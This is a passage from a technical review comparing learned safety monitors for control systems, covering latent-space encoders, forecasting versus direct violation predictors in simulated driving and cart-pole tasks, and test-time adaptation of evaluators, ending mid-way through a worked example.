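Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare encoders in a simulated U-shaped maze with seven free squares. A planner pushes a ball towards a goal, and each episode places a block in a random free square. The encoders receive two consecutive color images of 64 by 64 pixels, plus the ball's position and velocity. Only the images show the block. Each action consists of five pushes and counts as a hazard if the pushes or the braking that follows bring the ball into contact with the block or a wall.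 The data come from 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each, and 16.8% of the transitions are hazards.

The three encoder designs use the safety labels in different places:

- **Planner latent.** The world model learns without safety labels, and a classifier then learns to predict hazards from its 192-number vector.
- **Joint training.** The same world model gains a label predictor, whose loss joins its training loss with a weight of one.
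- **Separate safety encoder.** The world model stays as it was, and a second, convolutional encoder learns a 20-number vector for predicting hazards and braking time. Four of the 20 numbers are the ball's position and velocity.

To measure the overlap, Mootz and colleagues divided each latent space into 100 clusters and the actions into nine bins. They then trained the same small classifier on each latent and set its threshold by conformal calibration, so that each filter should accept about 2% of hazards.

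| | Planner latent | Joint training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 0.302 | 0.318 | 0.161 |
| All hazards accepted | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 0.153 | 0.116 | 0.029 |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

The filter with a separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the other two, while accepting hazards at almost the same rate. The trained filters can refuse far less than the overlap because they can make different decisions within a cell and may miss a few hazards.

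The scene pairs directly test whether a latent vector contains information about the block. In each of 600 pairs, the ball and the action are identical and only the block has moved, so the action is hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. With the planner latent, the two vectors in a pair were typically about a hundred-thousandth as far apart as the vectors of hazard scenes from different pairs. The filter using this latent rejected the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. The block was plainly visible in the images, so this encoder had discarded the information about it.

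The scene pairs are better evidence of what a latent loses than the refusal rates are. A classifier given only the ball's position and velocity refused 55.6% of safe actions, compared with 30.2% for one given the planner latent, although neither input usefully shows the block. A classifier given the full state, including the block, refused 25.9%, more than the one given the safety latent. Refusal rates therefore depend on how easily a small classifier can use its input, as well as on what information the input contains. The input's format cannot explain the scene pairs in the same way, because a classifier cannot tell two scenes apart when their vectors are practically identical.

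The table also shows that a low average error rate can hide a high one for a particular type of hazard. The planner-latent filter accepts only 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3% of those that the block causes. The average is low because the filter accepts a smaller share of the hazards caused by walls, which never move and which it can locate from the ball's position alone.

With the separate-encoder filter, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, as many as with no filter, while block contacts fell from 11% of episodes to 1% and wall contacts from 37% to 6%. The planner reached 39% of goals when the filter used the planner latent and 32% with joint training, though both had fewer wall contacts than the separate encoder.

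These results come from one environment and one world model, with a single training run each for the planner latent and the joint version. The separate encoder's ranking stays the same with 200 clusters instead of 100, where the overlaps are 0.84–0.86, 0.78–0.81 and 0.37. But this encoder also differs from the others in architecture and size, so the experiment doesn't show that its training labels alone made the difference. The case against joint training is even weaker, because Mootz and colleagues report results only for a label weight of one. Mao and colleagues used a weight of 4,096 and also saw little change, though the hazard in their systems was already hard to miss.

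### What the camera cannot show

In the maze, the block was in every image. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the camera never records the quantity that matters. It distinguishes an estimation gap, where the observations don't reveal whether the system is unsafe now, from a prediction gap, where a failure is visible once it happens but can't be reliably forecast from the observations.

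In an experiment on the estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. An ordinary color camera shows some melting but not the temperature, while an infrared camera measures heat. With a safety filter trained with both cameras, the arm lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With a filter trained with the color camera alone, it lifted the pan in three.

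In the experiment on the prediction gap, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The color camera can detect spilled grains but can't see inside the bottle, while a touch sensor in the gripper gives some indication of whether it is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. The model with touch did so once.

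Kim and colleagues propose a diagnostic for each gap. The first estimates how much of the uncertainty about the present safety label an observation removes, on a scale from 0 to 1. It trains a simple linear classifier on the encoder's output and calculates

$$\frac{I(Y;X)}{H(Y)} \ \ge\ \frac{H(Y) - H(P,Q)}{H(Y)},$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and $H(P,Q)$ is the classifier's average log loss. For the wax, the color images score 0.22 and the infrared images 0.80. Plain accuracy makes the color camera look much better, at 87% against 97%, because guessing "safe" is usually right. For the rice, color images score 0.96, which confirms that the camera recognises a spill once it has happened.

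The second diagnostic has the world model forecast 16 steps without new images and checks the predicted labels. The two rice models have nearly equal F1 scores overall, 0.988 and 0.991. In the few hard cases where they disagree, the camera-only model scores 0 and the model with touch scores 0.738, a difference that barely shows in the overall scores.

The first diagnostic can give a low score even when the image contains the information. The formula gives only a lower bound, and the linear classifier takes the encoder's output as its input, so the encoder may have dropped the information or stored it in a form that a linear classifier can't use. In the wax task, the image does lack the information, because a color camera does not measure heat. For a less obvious quantity, a better test is to compare two scenes that differ only in the hazard. If the images are identical, the camera did not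 capture the difference, and if the images differ but the vectors match, the encoder discarded it.

The remedy depends on whether the encoder discarded the information or the image never contained it. A new encoder trained on safety labels recovered the block in the maze, but it could not recover the contents of an opaque bottle. A longer history of images might help with the wax, because the pan's temperature depends partly on how long it has been on the hotplate. It would not help with the bottle unless the images showed someone filling it.

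For each gap, Kim and colleagues tried a remedy that needs only a color camera at run time. For the wax, they trained a world model to reconstruct both color and infrared images from color images alone. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, the score for information about present safety did not improve (0.15, against 0.22 before), and the filter acted earlier and at more variable temperatures than the one with an infrared camera. The extra training seems to have taught the model that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not how to estimate the wax's temperature.

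Without such training, a filter may learn to avoid images that show a failure instead of the failure itself. Kim and colleagues show this with a simulated vehicle that heats up inside a hot zone, where burning is visible in ordinary images only after the vehicle has left. The filter trained on those images kept the vehicle in the zone until it overheated, while the one that also had infrared images steered it out in time.

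In the rice experiment, the world model stayed the same, but conformal calibration lowered the predicted spill probability at which the robot stops, with a target of accepting at most about 12% of spills. The new threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. Both robots then spilled in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the robot with touch went ahead in 60% of trials and the camera-only robot in 18%. Calibration made the two about equally safe, but the camera-only robot refused most of the harmless pours because it lacked touch information.

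## Predicting safety directly or by forecasting

It is still disputed whether a monitor should predict safety directly from its images or forecast the future scene first. In 2024 Mao and colleagues found that direct predictors performed better over long horizons. They concluded the opposite in their 2025 article, but its scores clearly support that conclusion for only one of the three test systems.

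### One window, two routes

Suppose the simulated racing car is entering a bend, and the monitor has to predict whether it will be on the track 60 steps later. The window contains 15 grayscale images, or 61,440 brightness values.

Mao and colleagues describe two direct predictors. The simpler one is a convolutional neural network (CNN) that takes only the latest image, so it has no information about speed. Its convolutional layers reduce the image to 2,704 numbers, and three further layers reduce those to two scores, one for "safe" and one for "unsafe". The other is a long short-term memory network (LSTM) that processes all 15 latent vectors in the window in order, along with the commands. It updates a memory of 256 numbers after each vector, and a final layer converts this memory into "safe" and "unsafe" scores. In both predictors, a softmax function converts the scores into two positive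 numbers that add up to one.

Training compares the direct predictor's output for "safe", $q$, with the label recorded 60 steps after the window. The loss is cross-entropy, with the same formula as the autoencoder's safety loss. If a share $p$ of similar windows turn out safe, their average loss is lowest at $q = p$. Training therefore pushes $q$ toward the chance of safety, even though every label is 0 or 1.

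Direct predictors must be retrained for every new horizon. The 2024 racing experiments cover ten horizons, from 20 to 200 steps, so each direct design needed ten networks. The LSTM version can keep the same encoder across horizons.

The forecasting predictor starts with the same 15 latent vectors. A forecaster uses them to estimate the vector at step $i+60$, a decoder converts that estimate into an image, and an evaluator classifies whether the car in the image is on the track. In the 2025 version, there is no decoder, and the evaluator takes the forecast vectors as input. In both versions, the evaluator doesn't depend on the horizon, because a car on the grass looks the same at step $i+60$ as at step $i+120$.

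The forecaster can also serve several horizons if it works in small steps. It predicts the next vector, adds it to the window, drops the oldest vector and repeats. After 15 rounds the window contains only forecasts. The formal definitions in the two papers also allow a forecaster that jumps straight to step $i+k$, and it would need retraining for each horizon, as a direct predictor does. However, both papers discuss problems typical of small steps, such as compounding errors.

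Forecasting in small steps is also difficult because the forecaster in the 2024 paper takes commands as well as latent vectors, and the controller has not yet issued the commands for the next 60 steps. The monitor must therefore forecast the commands too or do without them. The 2025 article mentions forecasted commands as a possible extra input.

If it had worked, the time-to-violation monitor mentioned earlier would have covered every horizon with one direct network. Mao and colleagues attribute its failure to a complex and insufficiently regularized prediction space. Incomplete recordings may also have contributed. A recording that ends before the car leaves the track gives only a minimum for the time to the next violation, so a network trained on exact times has no obvious target for it.

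### What the forecasters learn

The image forecaster in the 2024 paper is a convolutional LSTM. An ordinary LSTM updates its memory $c_t$ and output $s_t$ with every new input:

$$c_t = a_t \odot c_{t-1} + b_t \odot g_t, \qquad s_t = r_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $g_t$ is the new content, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the gates $a_t$, $b_t$ and $r_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that control, respectively, how much old memory to keep, how much new content to write and how much of the memory to output. In a convolutional LSTM, the memory is a stack of pictures. The network computes the gates at each pixel from the nearby parts of the new image and the previous output. This suits motion because an object usually moves only a short distance between frames.

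The published 2024 paper gives the image forecaster's loss as cross-entropy averaged over pixels, while the longer version gives it as mean squared error. Both losses have the same best prediction for a pixel, which is its average brightness over all the futures that could follow the window.

The latent forecasters learn to predict the vectors that the encoder produces from the real future images. Their loss is the mean squared error between forecast and true vectors, so this part of the training needs no safety labels. The 2025 article compares three designs:

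- **LSTM.** It reads the window from the oldest vector to the newest.
- **Bidirectional LSTM.** A second pass reads the window from newest to oldest, and the network combines the two.
- **Transformer.** Each vector in the window becomes a weighted mixture of all of them, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. This mechanism is called attention. It links the first and last images directly, whereas an LSTM must carry information about the first image through 14 updates.

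According to the 2025 article, attention uses "both past and future context". At run time this can only mean earlier and later positions inside the window, because images from after step $i$ don't exist yet.

Minimising squared error can produce misleading forecasts when the future is uncertain. In the earlier example of ten similar moments, seven cars run parallel to the edge and three slide outwards. Suppose that at step $i+60$ the seven are 1 metre from the middle of the track, the three are 5 metres from it, and the track ends at 3 metres. The position forecast that minimises squared error is the average, 2.2 metres. An evaluator would judge a car there to be safely on the track, though the true chance of that is only 0.7. The same can happen with latent vectors, and the average of two vectors may not correspond to any real scene. A direct predictor avoids the problem because it averages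 the labels instead of the scenes.

One remedy is to forecast a distribution of possible futures, as Ha and Schmidhuber did in their world model. The 2024 results include a forecaster labelled "md-LSTM", which is probably a network of this type (md would stand for mixture density). For single controllers on the racing car, its F1 is above 99% at the longer horizons, but these scores give no evidence that the remedy works. The missed-violation rate at those horizons is undefined, which happens only when the test data contain no unsafe cases.

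### How forecast errors grow

A forecaster that works in small steps uses its own output as input, so early errors affect everything later. Suppose it makes an error of at most $\varepsilon$ when it starts from true vectors, and magnifies any difference between two starting points by at most a factor $\lambda$ per step. If $e_j$ is the size of the error after $j$ steps, then

$$e_{j+1} \le \lambda e_j + \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_k \le \varepsilon\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots + \lambda^{k-1}).$$

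The bound depends heavily on $\lambda$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it takes these values:

| Factor $\lambda$ | After 60 steps | After 180 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| 1.02 | 1.14 | 17.2 |

The KL term in the encoder's training pulls the entries of a latent vector towards a standard normal distribution, so they mostly vary by about one unit. At that scale, an error of 0.49 may still leave a recognisable scene, but an error of 17 leaves nothing useful.

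In a well-controlled system, the controller corrects small deviations, for example by steering a car back on course. Near a violation, deviations tend to grow, as when a car starts to slide or a pole starts to tip. A forecaster that has learned this motion correctly will also magnify small errors in its starting point, so its forecasts are likely to be least accurate in the situations the monitor must detect.

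A direct predictor doesn't feed its own output back in, so its errors don't accumulate this way. A forecasting predictor is also a function from the window to an answer, and a large enough direct network could represent it. Forecasting therefore can't add information, and any advantage must come from training. A direct predictor learns from one yes-or-no label per window, whereas a latent forecaster learns from 32 numbers for every future image. The 2025 article makes a related argument, that it is easier to learn how scenes develop and which scenes are safe as separate tasks. The drawback is that the forecaster must predict all 32 numbers equally well, including those with no bearing on safety.

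### Direct predictors did better in 2024

In the 2024 experiments, forecasting predictors fell behind direct predictors as the horizon grew. Mao and colleagues had expected direct predictors to do better at short horizons and forecasting predictors to do better at long ones. The table gives F1, then the missed-violation rate, for racing-car predictors each trained on a single controller. All figures are percentages, averaged over the controllers.

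| Predictor | 20 steps | 60 steps | 120 steps | 180 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, LSTM on latent vectors | 96.7 / 3.4 | 87.8 / 17.7 | 79.2 / 33.9 | 74.9 / 37.3 |
| Direct, CNN on latest image | 92.3 / 9.1 | 83.3 / 24.6 | 77.3 / 36.3 | 71.4 / 43.7 |
| Latent forecast, evaluator "e" | 92.8 / 11.1 | 74.9 / 29.7 | 47.3 / 21.0 | 38.0 / 18.7 |
| Latent forecast, evaluator "v" | 93.5 / 45.0 | 80.9 / 84.8 | 69.8 / 84.0 | 63.6 / 86.3 |
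| Image forecast, best evaluator by F1 | 37.8 / 16.2 | 36.3 / 23.4 | 34.7 / 37.4 | 33.3 / 11.0 |

At a horizon of 20 steps, latent forecasting has an F1 three or four points lower than the direct LSTM. At 180 steps, it is 11 points lower with one evaluator and 37 with the other. The cart pole results are similar. At 27 steps, the longest horizon, the direct LSTM has an F1 of 86.7%, and latent forecasting has 21.9% or 51.2%, depending on the evaluator. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning coherent latent dynamics over long periods.

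Forecasting had one advantage, a lower missed-violation rate on the racing car. With evaluator "e" at 180 steps, the forecasting predictor misses 18.7% of violations, half the direct LSTM's rate. But a monitor can always miss fewer violations by predicting "unsafe" more often. If half the test cases are safe, this missed-violation rate and an F1 of 38.0% imply that the predictor correctly identifies only about 28% of safe cases. Its accuracy would then be about 55%, against about 72% for the direct LSTM. These conversions are rough because the published scores are averages over controllers that differ widely. Evaluator "v" has the opposite bias and labels most unsafe cases safe. So the forecasts contained little usable information about safety at 180 steps, and the choice of evaluator mostly determined which kind of error the monitor made.

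Results also vary widely between controllers. For the cart pole at 12 steps, evaluator "e" has an average F1 of 29.3% with a standard deviation of 40.5 points, so some controllers must have had usable forecasts while others had almost none. Errors that grow steadily over the forecast can't fully explain the low scores, because evaluator "v" has an F1 of only 29.9% at 12 steps but 64.9% at 21.

Of the two direct predictors, the one with a history of images does better, mainly when predicting a short way ahead. The LSTM, which takes 15 images, beats the single-image CNN by 4.4 points of F1 at 20 steps but by only 0.3 points at 200. A plausible reason is that the car's present speed and direction largely determine where it will be in 20 steps, while the bends ahead and the controller's reactions to them matter more over 200.

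### Forecasting vectors worked better than forecasting images

The table also shows why later work concentrates on latent vectors. On the racing car, image forecasting never reaches an F1 of 40%, even at 20 steps, where latent forecasting exceeds 92%. On the cart pole, image forecasting fails completely from six steps onward.

Mao and colleagues give two reasons: a compact latent vector makes motion easier to learn, and image forecasters distort their pictures more, which causes the evaluator to make errors. They also note that image forecasting gets worse once the horizon exceeds the length of the training sequences. This would fit the cart pole results, where the collapse comes between three and six steps, if the training sequences were as long as the monitor's five-image window.

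The racing results do not support the claim that latent predictors are better on missed violations as well as on F1. With two of its three evaluators, image forecasting misses at most 3% of violations, far fewer than latent forecasting. But its F1 with those evaluators is below 7%, so it must classify nearly every safe case as unsafe. Its low missed-violation rate therefore has no practical value, and the F1 comparison is enough to favour latent forecasting.

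The 2025 article again defines an image-forecasting pipeline but gives no scores for it. The evidence against image forecasting is therefore limited to one convolutional LSTM from 2024. There are many stronger video prediction models, and these experiments don't show how well they would do.

### One monitor for several controllers

Mao and colleagues found no significant difference in F1 between direct predictors trained on one controller's runs and those trained on several controllers' runs. They had expected the single-controller monitors to do better because they have less variety to learn. On the racing car, the single-controller and multi-controller LSTMs score 96.7% and 96.6% at 20 steps, 80.9% and 80.8% at 100 steps, and 74.9% and 70.7% at 180 steps. Even the gap at 180 steps is smaller than the standard deviations, which are about six points.

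They also report that the direct predictors trained across controllers miss slightly fewer violations than the controller-specific ones. For the racing-car LSTM, this holds only from 120 steps on. At 60 steps, the LSTM trained across controllers misses 22.0% of violations and the controller-specific one 17.7%. The clearest gain is on the cart pole at 27 steps, where the LSTM trained across controllers misses 1.2% of violations and the controller-specific one 20.8%, at nearly the same F1.

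In the racing results, the CNN and the LSTM trained across controllers have identical missed-violation rates, with identical standard deviations, at 120, 140, 160 and 180 steps. This match is a reason for caution about those rates, and the F1 comparison for the LSTM is probably more reliable.

The effect of training forecasting predictors across controllers depends on the system. On the cart pole at 27 steps, this training raises F1 from 21.9% to 62.6% with one evaluator and from 51.2% to 70.5% with the other. On the racing car at 180 steps, F1 rises from 38.0% to 54.2% with evaluator "e" but falls from 63.6% to 59.9% with evaluator "v". The missed-violation rate with "e" also rises, from 18.7% to 68.4%, so much of the apparent gain comes from predicting "safe" more often.

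The 2024 paper concludes that direct predictors get their versatility "virtually for free". This conclusion is fair for a monitor that serves several known controllers, but the tests included no new controllers.

### The reversal in 2025

Mao and colleagues announced the 2025 version as their earlier family of predictors "now with transformers and quantization", where quantization means the codebook of a VQ-VAE. The article concludes that forecasting predictors outperform direct ones and that direct predictors get worse faster as the horizon grows. The four direct models are a CNN, an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM and a Transformer. The four forecasting models are an LSTM, a bidirectional LSTM, a Transformer and a VQ-Transformer, which is a Transformer with a codebook.

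The next table gives each design's best F1 among the four models and the range of their missed-violation rates, in percent.

| System and horizon | Best F1, direct | Best F1, forecasting | Missed violations, direct | Missed violations, forecasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car, 60 | 88.04 | 94.55 | 25–27 | 17–29 |
| Racing car, 120 | 80.89 | 89.35 | 35–39 | 24–31 |
| Racing car, 180 | 75.09 | 79.03 | 43–54 | 34–36 |
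| Cart pole, 10 | 99.65 | 99.65 | 5–14 | 3–15 |
| Cart pole, 20 | 94.45 | 99.11 | 22–34 | 17–31 |
| Cart pole, 30 | 95.21 | 95.21 | 34–37 | 28–46 |
| Donkey Car, 30 | 88.99 | 88.18 | 25–27 | 29–41 |
| Donkey Car, 60 | 83.73 | 83.73 | 31–37 | 27–35 |
| Donkey Car, 90 | 77.18 | 77.18 | 39–48 | 37–48 |

Forecasting has the higher best F1 in four of the nine comparisons, direct prediction has the higher score in one, and the other four are exact ties. For both the cart pole and the Donkey Car, the two methods tie at the longest horizon, where forecasting was expected to do better.

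On the racing car at 180 steps, forecasting leads only because of the VQ-Transformer, which has an F1 of 79.03%. The four direct models score between 73.83% and 75.09%. The other three forecasting models, including the ordinary LSTM and Transformer, score 73.60%, 70.18% and 61.54%, below all four direct models, including the simplest CNN.

The VQ-Transformer leads the best direct model by 6.5 points at 60 steps, 8.5 at 120 and 3.9 at 180. If forecasting helped more at longer horizons, the lead should keep growing, but it shrinks between 120 and 180 steps. The 2025 article gives no standard deviations for these scores. The 2024 study suggests that the 3.9-point lead is within ordinary variation, since F1 for its direct LSTM at 180 steps had a standard deviation of about six points.

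The claim that direct predictors degrade faster holds for the Donkey Car, where the direct models lose an average of 13.4 points of F1 between 30 and 90 steps and the forecasting models lose 10.3. On the cart pole, both lose an average of about 10 points. On the racing car, the forecasting models lose more, averaging 17.5 points between 60 and 180 steps compared with 12.9 for the direct models, mainly because the bidirectional LSTM forecaster falls from 90.17% to 61.54%.

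Several scores in the 2025 results match to the second decimal. For the cart pole at 10 steps, three models have an F1 of 99.65%. In five other cases, two models share a score for the same system and horizon, and one of the two is always the direct CNN. Models with matching F1 scores have different missed-violation rates. All four ties in the table come from these matching scores, so the ties are weak evidence that the two designs are equally good.

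### Fewer missed violations, but compared with what?

The best evidence for forecasting is its missed-violation rate on the racing car, where every forecasting model misses fewer violations than every direct model at 120 and 180 steps. On the cart pole, the ranges of missed-violation rates for the two kinds of model overlap at all three horizons.

The 2025 article also claims that forecasting models miss fewer violations than direct models for the Donkey Car. On average they do at 60 steps, missing 31% against 34%. At 90 steps the averages are almost equal, and at 30 steps all four forecasting models miss more violations than any direct model.

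Part of the racing-car advantage may again reflect a greater tendency to answer "unsafe". The scores at 180 steps imply the following trade-offs if half the test cases are safe:

| Model at 180 steps | Missed violations | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct LSTM | 45% | 13% | 71% |
| Direct Transformer | 43% | 15% | 71% |
| Forecasting LSTM | 35% | 21% | 72% |
| Forecasting VQ-Transformer | 36% | 11% | 76% |

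The forecasting LSTM misses fewer violations than the direct models but raises more false alarms, with about the same accuracy. Raising a direct model's threshold for "safe" might have produced a similar balance. Only the VQ-Transformer has lower rates of both errors than the direct LSTM and Transformer. Plotting the two error rates against each other at every threshold would show how much of the difference is due to the thresholds.

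The direct LSTM also misses more violations in the 2025 paper than in the 2024 paper. All the 2025 predictors learn from images paired with commands, so the fairest comparison is with the 2024 models trained across controllers. At 180 steps, the direct LSTM missed 31.8% of violations in 2024 and 44.6% in 2025. The 2024 figure is slightly lower than that of any 2025 forecasting model, so the advantage of forecasting at 180 steps depends on which direct predictor serves as the baseline. The older predictor isn't necessarily better, because the test data may differ between the papers. At 120 steps, the forecasting models miss 24% to 31% of violations, still fewer than the 33.4% missed by the 2024 LSTM.

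### Neither attention nor the codebook explains the change

In the 2025 article's results, the Transformer forecaster has a higher F1 than the LSTM forecaster in two of the nine cases, the racing car at 120 steps and the cart pole at 30, and a lower F1 in the other seven. It also misses fewer violations in just two cases, one of them by a tenth of a point. These results contradict the article's claim that attention brings "consistent improvements" in both F1 and missed violations at all horizons.

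The VQ-Transformer does better, with a higher F1 than the LSTM forecaster in seven cases, but it misses fewer violations in only three. Its advantage over the ordinary Transformer comes from the codebook, since both use attention. The codebook raises F1 at every horizon on the racing car and the Donkey Car but lowers it at every horizon on the cart pole. An LSTM forecaster with a codebook would show whether attention contributes anything, but the article doesn't include one.

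The plain LSTM forecaster, with neither addition, also improved between the papers. On the racing car at 180 steps, its F1 rose from 54.2% or 59.9% in 2024, depending on the evaluator, to 73.60% in 2025, and its missed-violation rate fell from about 70% to 35%. The direct LSTM gained only about four points of F1. Both papers used the same basic type of forecaster, so the improvement more likely came from something else, such as the evaluator, the training or the test data. The 2025 evaluator takes forecast vectors as input, whereas the 2024 evaluators took images decoded from those vectors. Swapping one component at a time would show which change mattered.

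The results favour a VQ-Transformer for the simulated racing car. For the Donkey Car, the direct CNN is far simpler than the forecasting models and equals or beats all of them on F1 at all three horizons. However, it misses somewhat more violations than some of them at 60 and 90 steps.

### What a 35% missed-violation rate means in use

When predicting 180 steps ahead, the best forecasters for the racing car miss about 35% of violations, wrongly predicting that the car will be safe. In those cases, a person or backup controller relying on the prediction would have no reason to step in.

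False alarms remain a problem too. In the earlier example with 10,000 moments and 100 violations, the direct CNN detected 46 violations and raised about 970 false alarms. At the error rates in the last table, the VQ-Transformer would detect 64 and raise about 1,120 false alarms. About one in 18 of its alarms would be real, compared with one in 22 for the CNN. Such alarms are too unreliable to trigger an automatic emergency stop, but they might be good enough to slow the car a little or start a closer check.

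A running monitor has several chances to detect each violation. The VQ-Transformer misses 36% of violations 180 steps ahead, 27% at 120 steps and 18% at 60. If these misses were independent, all three predictions would miss fewer than 2% of violations. But the same difficult situation is likely to cause errors at several horizons. In the worst case, every violation missed at 60 steps was also missed earlier, so up to 18% would go undetected. Violations detected only at the last check leave 60 steps to react instead of 180. Raising an alarm whenever any of the three predictions is "unsafe" would also add false alarms.

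For repeated checks, forecasting also has a practical advantage that F1 does not measure. A forecaster that works in small steps produces the scenes at 60, 120 and 180 steps in one run, and one evaluator can judge them all, whereas direct prediction needs three trained networks, one for each horizon. This matters most when the required horizon changes often, for instance with the car's speed, provided the evaluator can judge forecast scenes as reliably as real ones.

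## Judging whether a forecast image is safe

Real images are easy to classify for the evaluator at the end of a forecasting predictor. In the longer version of the 2024 paper, Mao and colleagues report that a small convolutional network classifies 99.7% of racing images and 98.8% of cart pole images correctly. At run time, however, the evaluator receives forecasts, which are often blurred or distorted. The image forecaster inverted some racing scenes, showing a light track through dark grass instead of a dark track through light grass.

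### Why forecast images have no labels

A network generates each forecast image, so the simulator has no true car position for labeling the image safe or unsafe.

Each training forecast has a real counterpart, the image recorded at step $i+k$, which has a safety label. Copying this label to the forecast could be a mistake. For example, if the real car has slid onto the grass but the forecast shows it on the asphalt, the copied label would be "unsafe" even though the forecast shows a safe scene.

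An evaluator trained on copied labels could still be useful, because it would learn how often each kind of forecast precedes a real violation. But it would suit only the forecaster and horizon it was trained on, since forecasts get worse at longer horizons. Mao and colleagues (2024) leave joint training of forecasters and evaluators to future work.

The attempted remedies aim to make the evaluator recognise what a distorted image shows. Even an evaluator that did this perfectly would repeat the forecaster's mistakes. If the forecast shows the car on the asphalt, the evaluator would label the image "safe", even if the real car ends up off the asphalt.

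### Training on distorted copies of real images

The simplest remedy is to distort real training images the way forecasts are distorted and keep their labels. In 2024 Mao and colleagues randomly changed the brightness of training images, inverted them and added Gaussian blur. A car on the grass is still on the grass after any of these changes, so the distorted images needed no new labels.

This prepares the evaluator only for distortions that someone has thought of. Brightness, inversion and blur affect the whole picture in a regular way, whereas a forecaster may bend one track edge or draw a faint pole in two places. Strong blur can also hide the few pixels that separate a car just inside the track from one just outside it, leaving a correct label that can't be determined from the picture.

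### A hand-written rule for the racing car

Mao and colleagues also wrote a rule that needs no training. It relies on two features of the racing simulator: the car stays at a fixed place in the image, and the track is darker than the grass. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, with asphalt at 0.4 and grass at 0.7. The rule then works like this:

1. Crop the image to the area immediately around the car.
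2. Take the mean brightness of the crop. A value near 0.4 means asphalt and a value near 0.7 means grass.
3. Take the median brightness of the whole image. If grass covers more than half of the picture, the median is 0.7 in a normal image and 0.3 in an inverted one.
4. If the median shows that the image is inverted, reverse the comparison, so that a light crop means asphalt.

The mean is a sensible choice because blur moves brightness between neighbouring pixels but barely changes their average. The median is less reliable because it drops to 0.4 in a normal image when a wide bend fills more than half of the picture with asphalt. A rule that treats every median below 0.5 as a sign of inversion would then mistake grass for asphalt and miss a violation.

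The published results give only limited evidence on whether the rule beats the trained evaluator. The 2024 results label the two evaluators "e" and "v", and "v" is probably the vision rule. If so, the rule missed about four times as many violations as the trained evaluator on latent forecasts 20 steps ahead. On image forecasts, the better of two versions of the rule had a higher F1 than the trained evaluator, but neither evaluator made those forecasts usable.

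The rule can't be used for the other systems. A cart pole evaluator has to measure an angle, and the Donkey Car's forward-facing camera doesn't show the car, so there is no patch of road around it to crop. Mao and colleagues accept that each evaluator is specific to its system, but argue that engineers don't have to design a state representation and a motion model, which would be just as specific.

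### Classifying the latent vector without decoding it

A latent evaluator classifies the 32 forecast numbers directly, which avoids any distortion from the decoder. However, the forecast vector can still be wrong or unlike any vector from a real image. The 2025 version is a small LSTM that assigns one label to a short sequence of forecast vectors.

### Adapting the evaluator to each image

The 2025 article adds test-time adaptation, which changes a trained network while it is in use, without new labels. The method comes from *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021), short for "marginal entropy minimization with one test point". It assumes that small alterations to a picture do not change what it shows, so a good classifier should give the same answer for every altered copy.

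Let $v_\theta(s \mid y)$ be the probability that an evaluator with weights $\theta$ gives to label $s$ for image $y$, where $s$ is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The method applies five steps to each forecast image.

1. Make $B$ altered copies of the image, $a_1(y), \dots, a_B(y)$.
2. Run the evaluator on every copy and average the probabilities:
$$\bar p_\theta(s \mid y) = \frac{v_\theta(s \mid a_1(y)) + \dots + v_\theta(s \mid a_B(y))}{B}.$$
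3. Compute the entropy of the average, a measure of its uncertainty:
$$L(\theta; y) = -\sum_{s \in \{0,1\}} \bar p_\theta(s \mid y)\,\ln \bar p_\theta(s \mid y).$$
4. Change the weights by one gradient step of size $\eta$ that lowers the entropy:
$$\theta^+ = \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta; y).$$
5. Run the adapted evaluator on the unaltered image and choose the label with the higher probability under $v_{\theta^+}$.

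With two labels, the entropy is 0 when the average is certain and $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ when it is split evenly. (The 2025 article describes its loss as "negative entropy", but its formula is the ordinary entropy given here. Minimising the negative would push the evaluator towards an even split.)

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. If an evaluator is certain that half of the copies are safe and that the other half are unsafe, each answer has zero entropy, but their average has maximum entropy. Minimising the entropy of the average therefore rewards agreement between copies as well as confidence.

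Mao and colleagues use seven kinds of alteration: automatic contrast, histogram equalization, rotation, solarization, shear, translation and posterization. Some suit distorted forecasts well, such as solarization, which inverts the brighter pixels and so resembles the inversions in the forecasts. For the cart pole, the alterations aren't guaranteed to preserve the meaning of the image, though the article describes all seven as doing so. A sideways shear of 0.1 tilts an upright pole by about 5.7 degrees, nearly the whole 6 degrees that count as safe. Agreement between the copies would then be the wrong goal, because the scenes they show would have different labels.

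### A worked example with two labels

Suppose the evaluator estimates the probability of being safe as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 for four altered copies of a forecast image, and as 0.48 for the unaltered image. Without adaptation, it would label the forecast "unsafe".

The average over the copies is 0.7, with an entropy of $-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 = 0.611$. To keep the arithmetic short, let the gradient step change only one weight, a number $b$ that is added to the log-odds of "safe" for every image. The effect of $b$ on the entropy is

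$$\frac{dL}{db} = \ln\frac{1-\bar p}{\bar p}\cdot\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_i(1-p_i) = -0.847 \times 0.175 = -0.148.$$

Raising $b$ lowers the entropy, so a step of size $\eta = 1$ raises it by 0.148.

| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Four copies | 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.91, 0.82, 0.73, 0.44 |
| Average of the copies | 0.70 | 0.73 |
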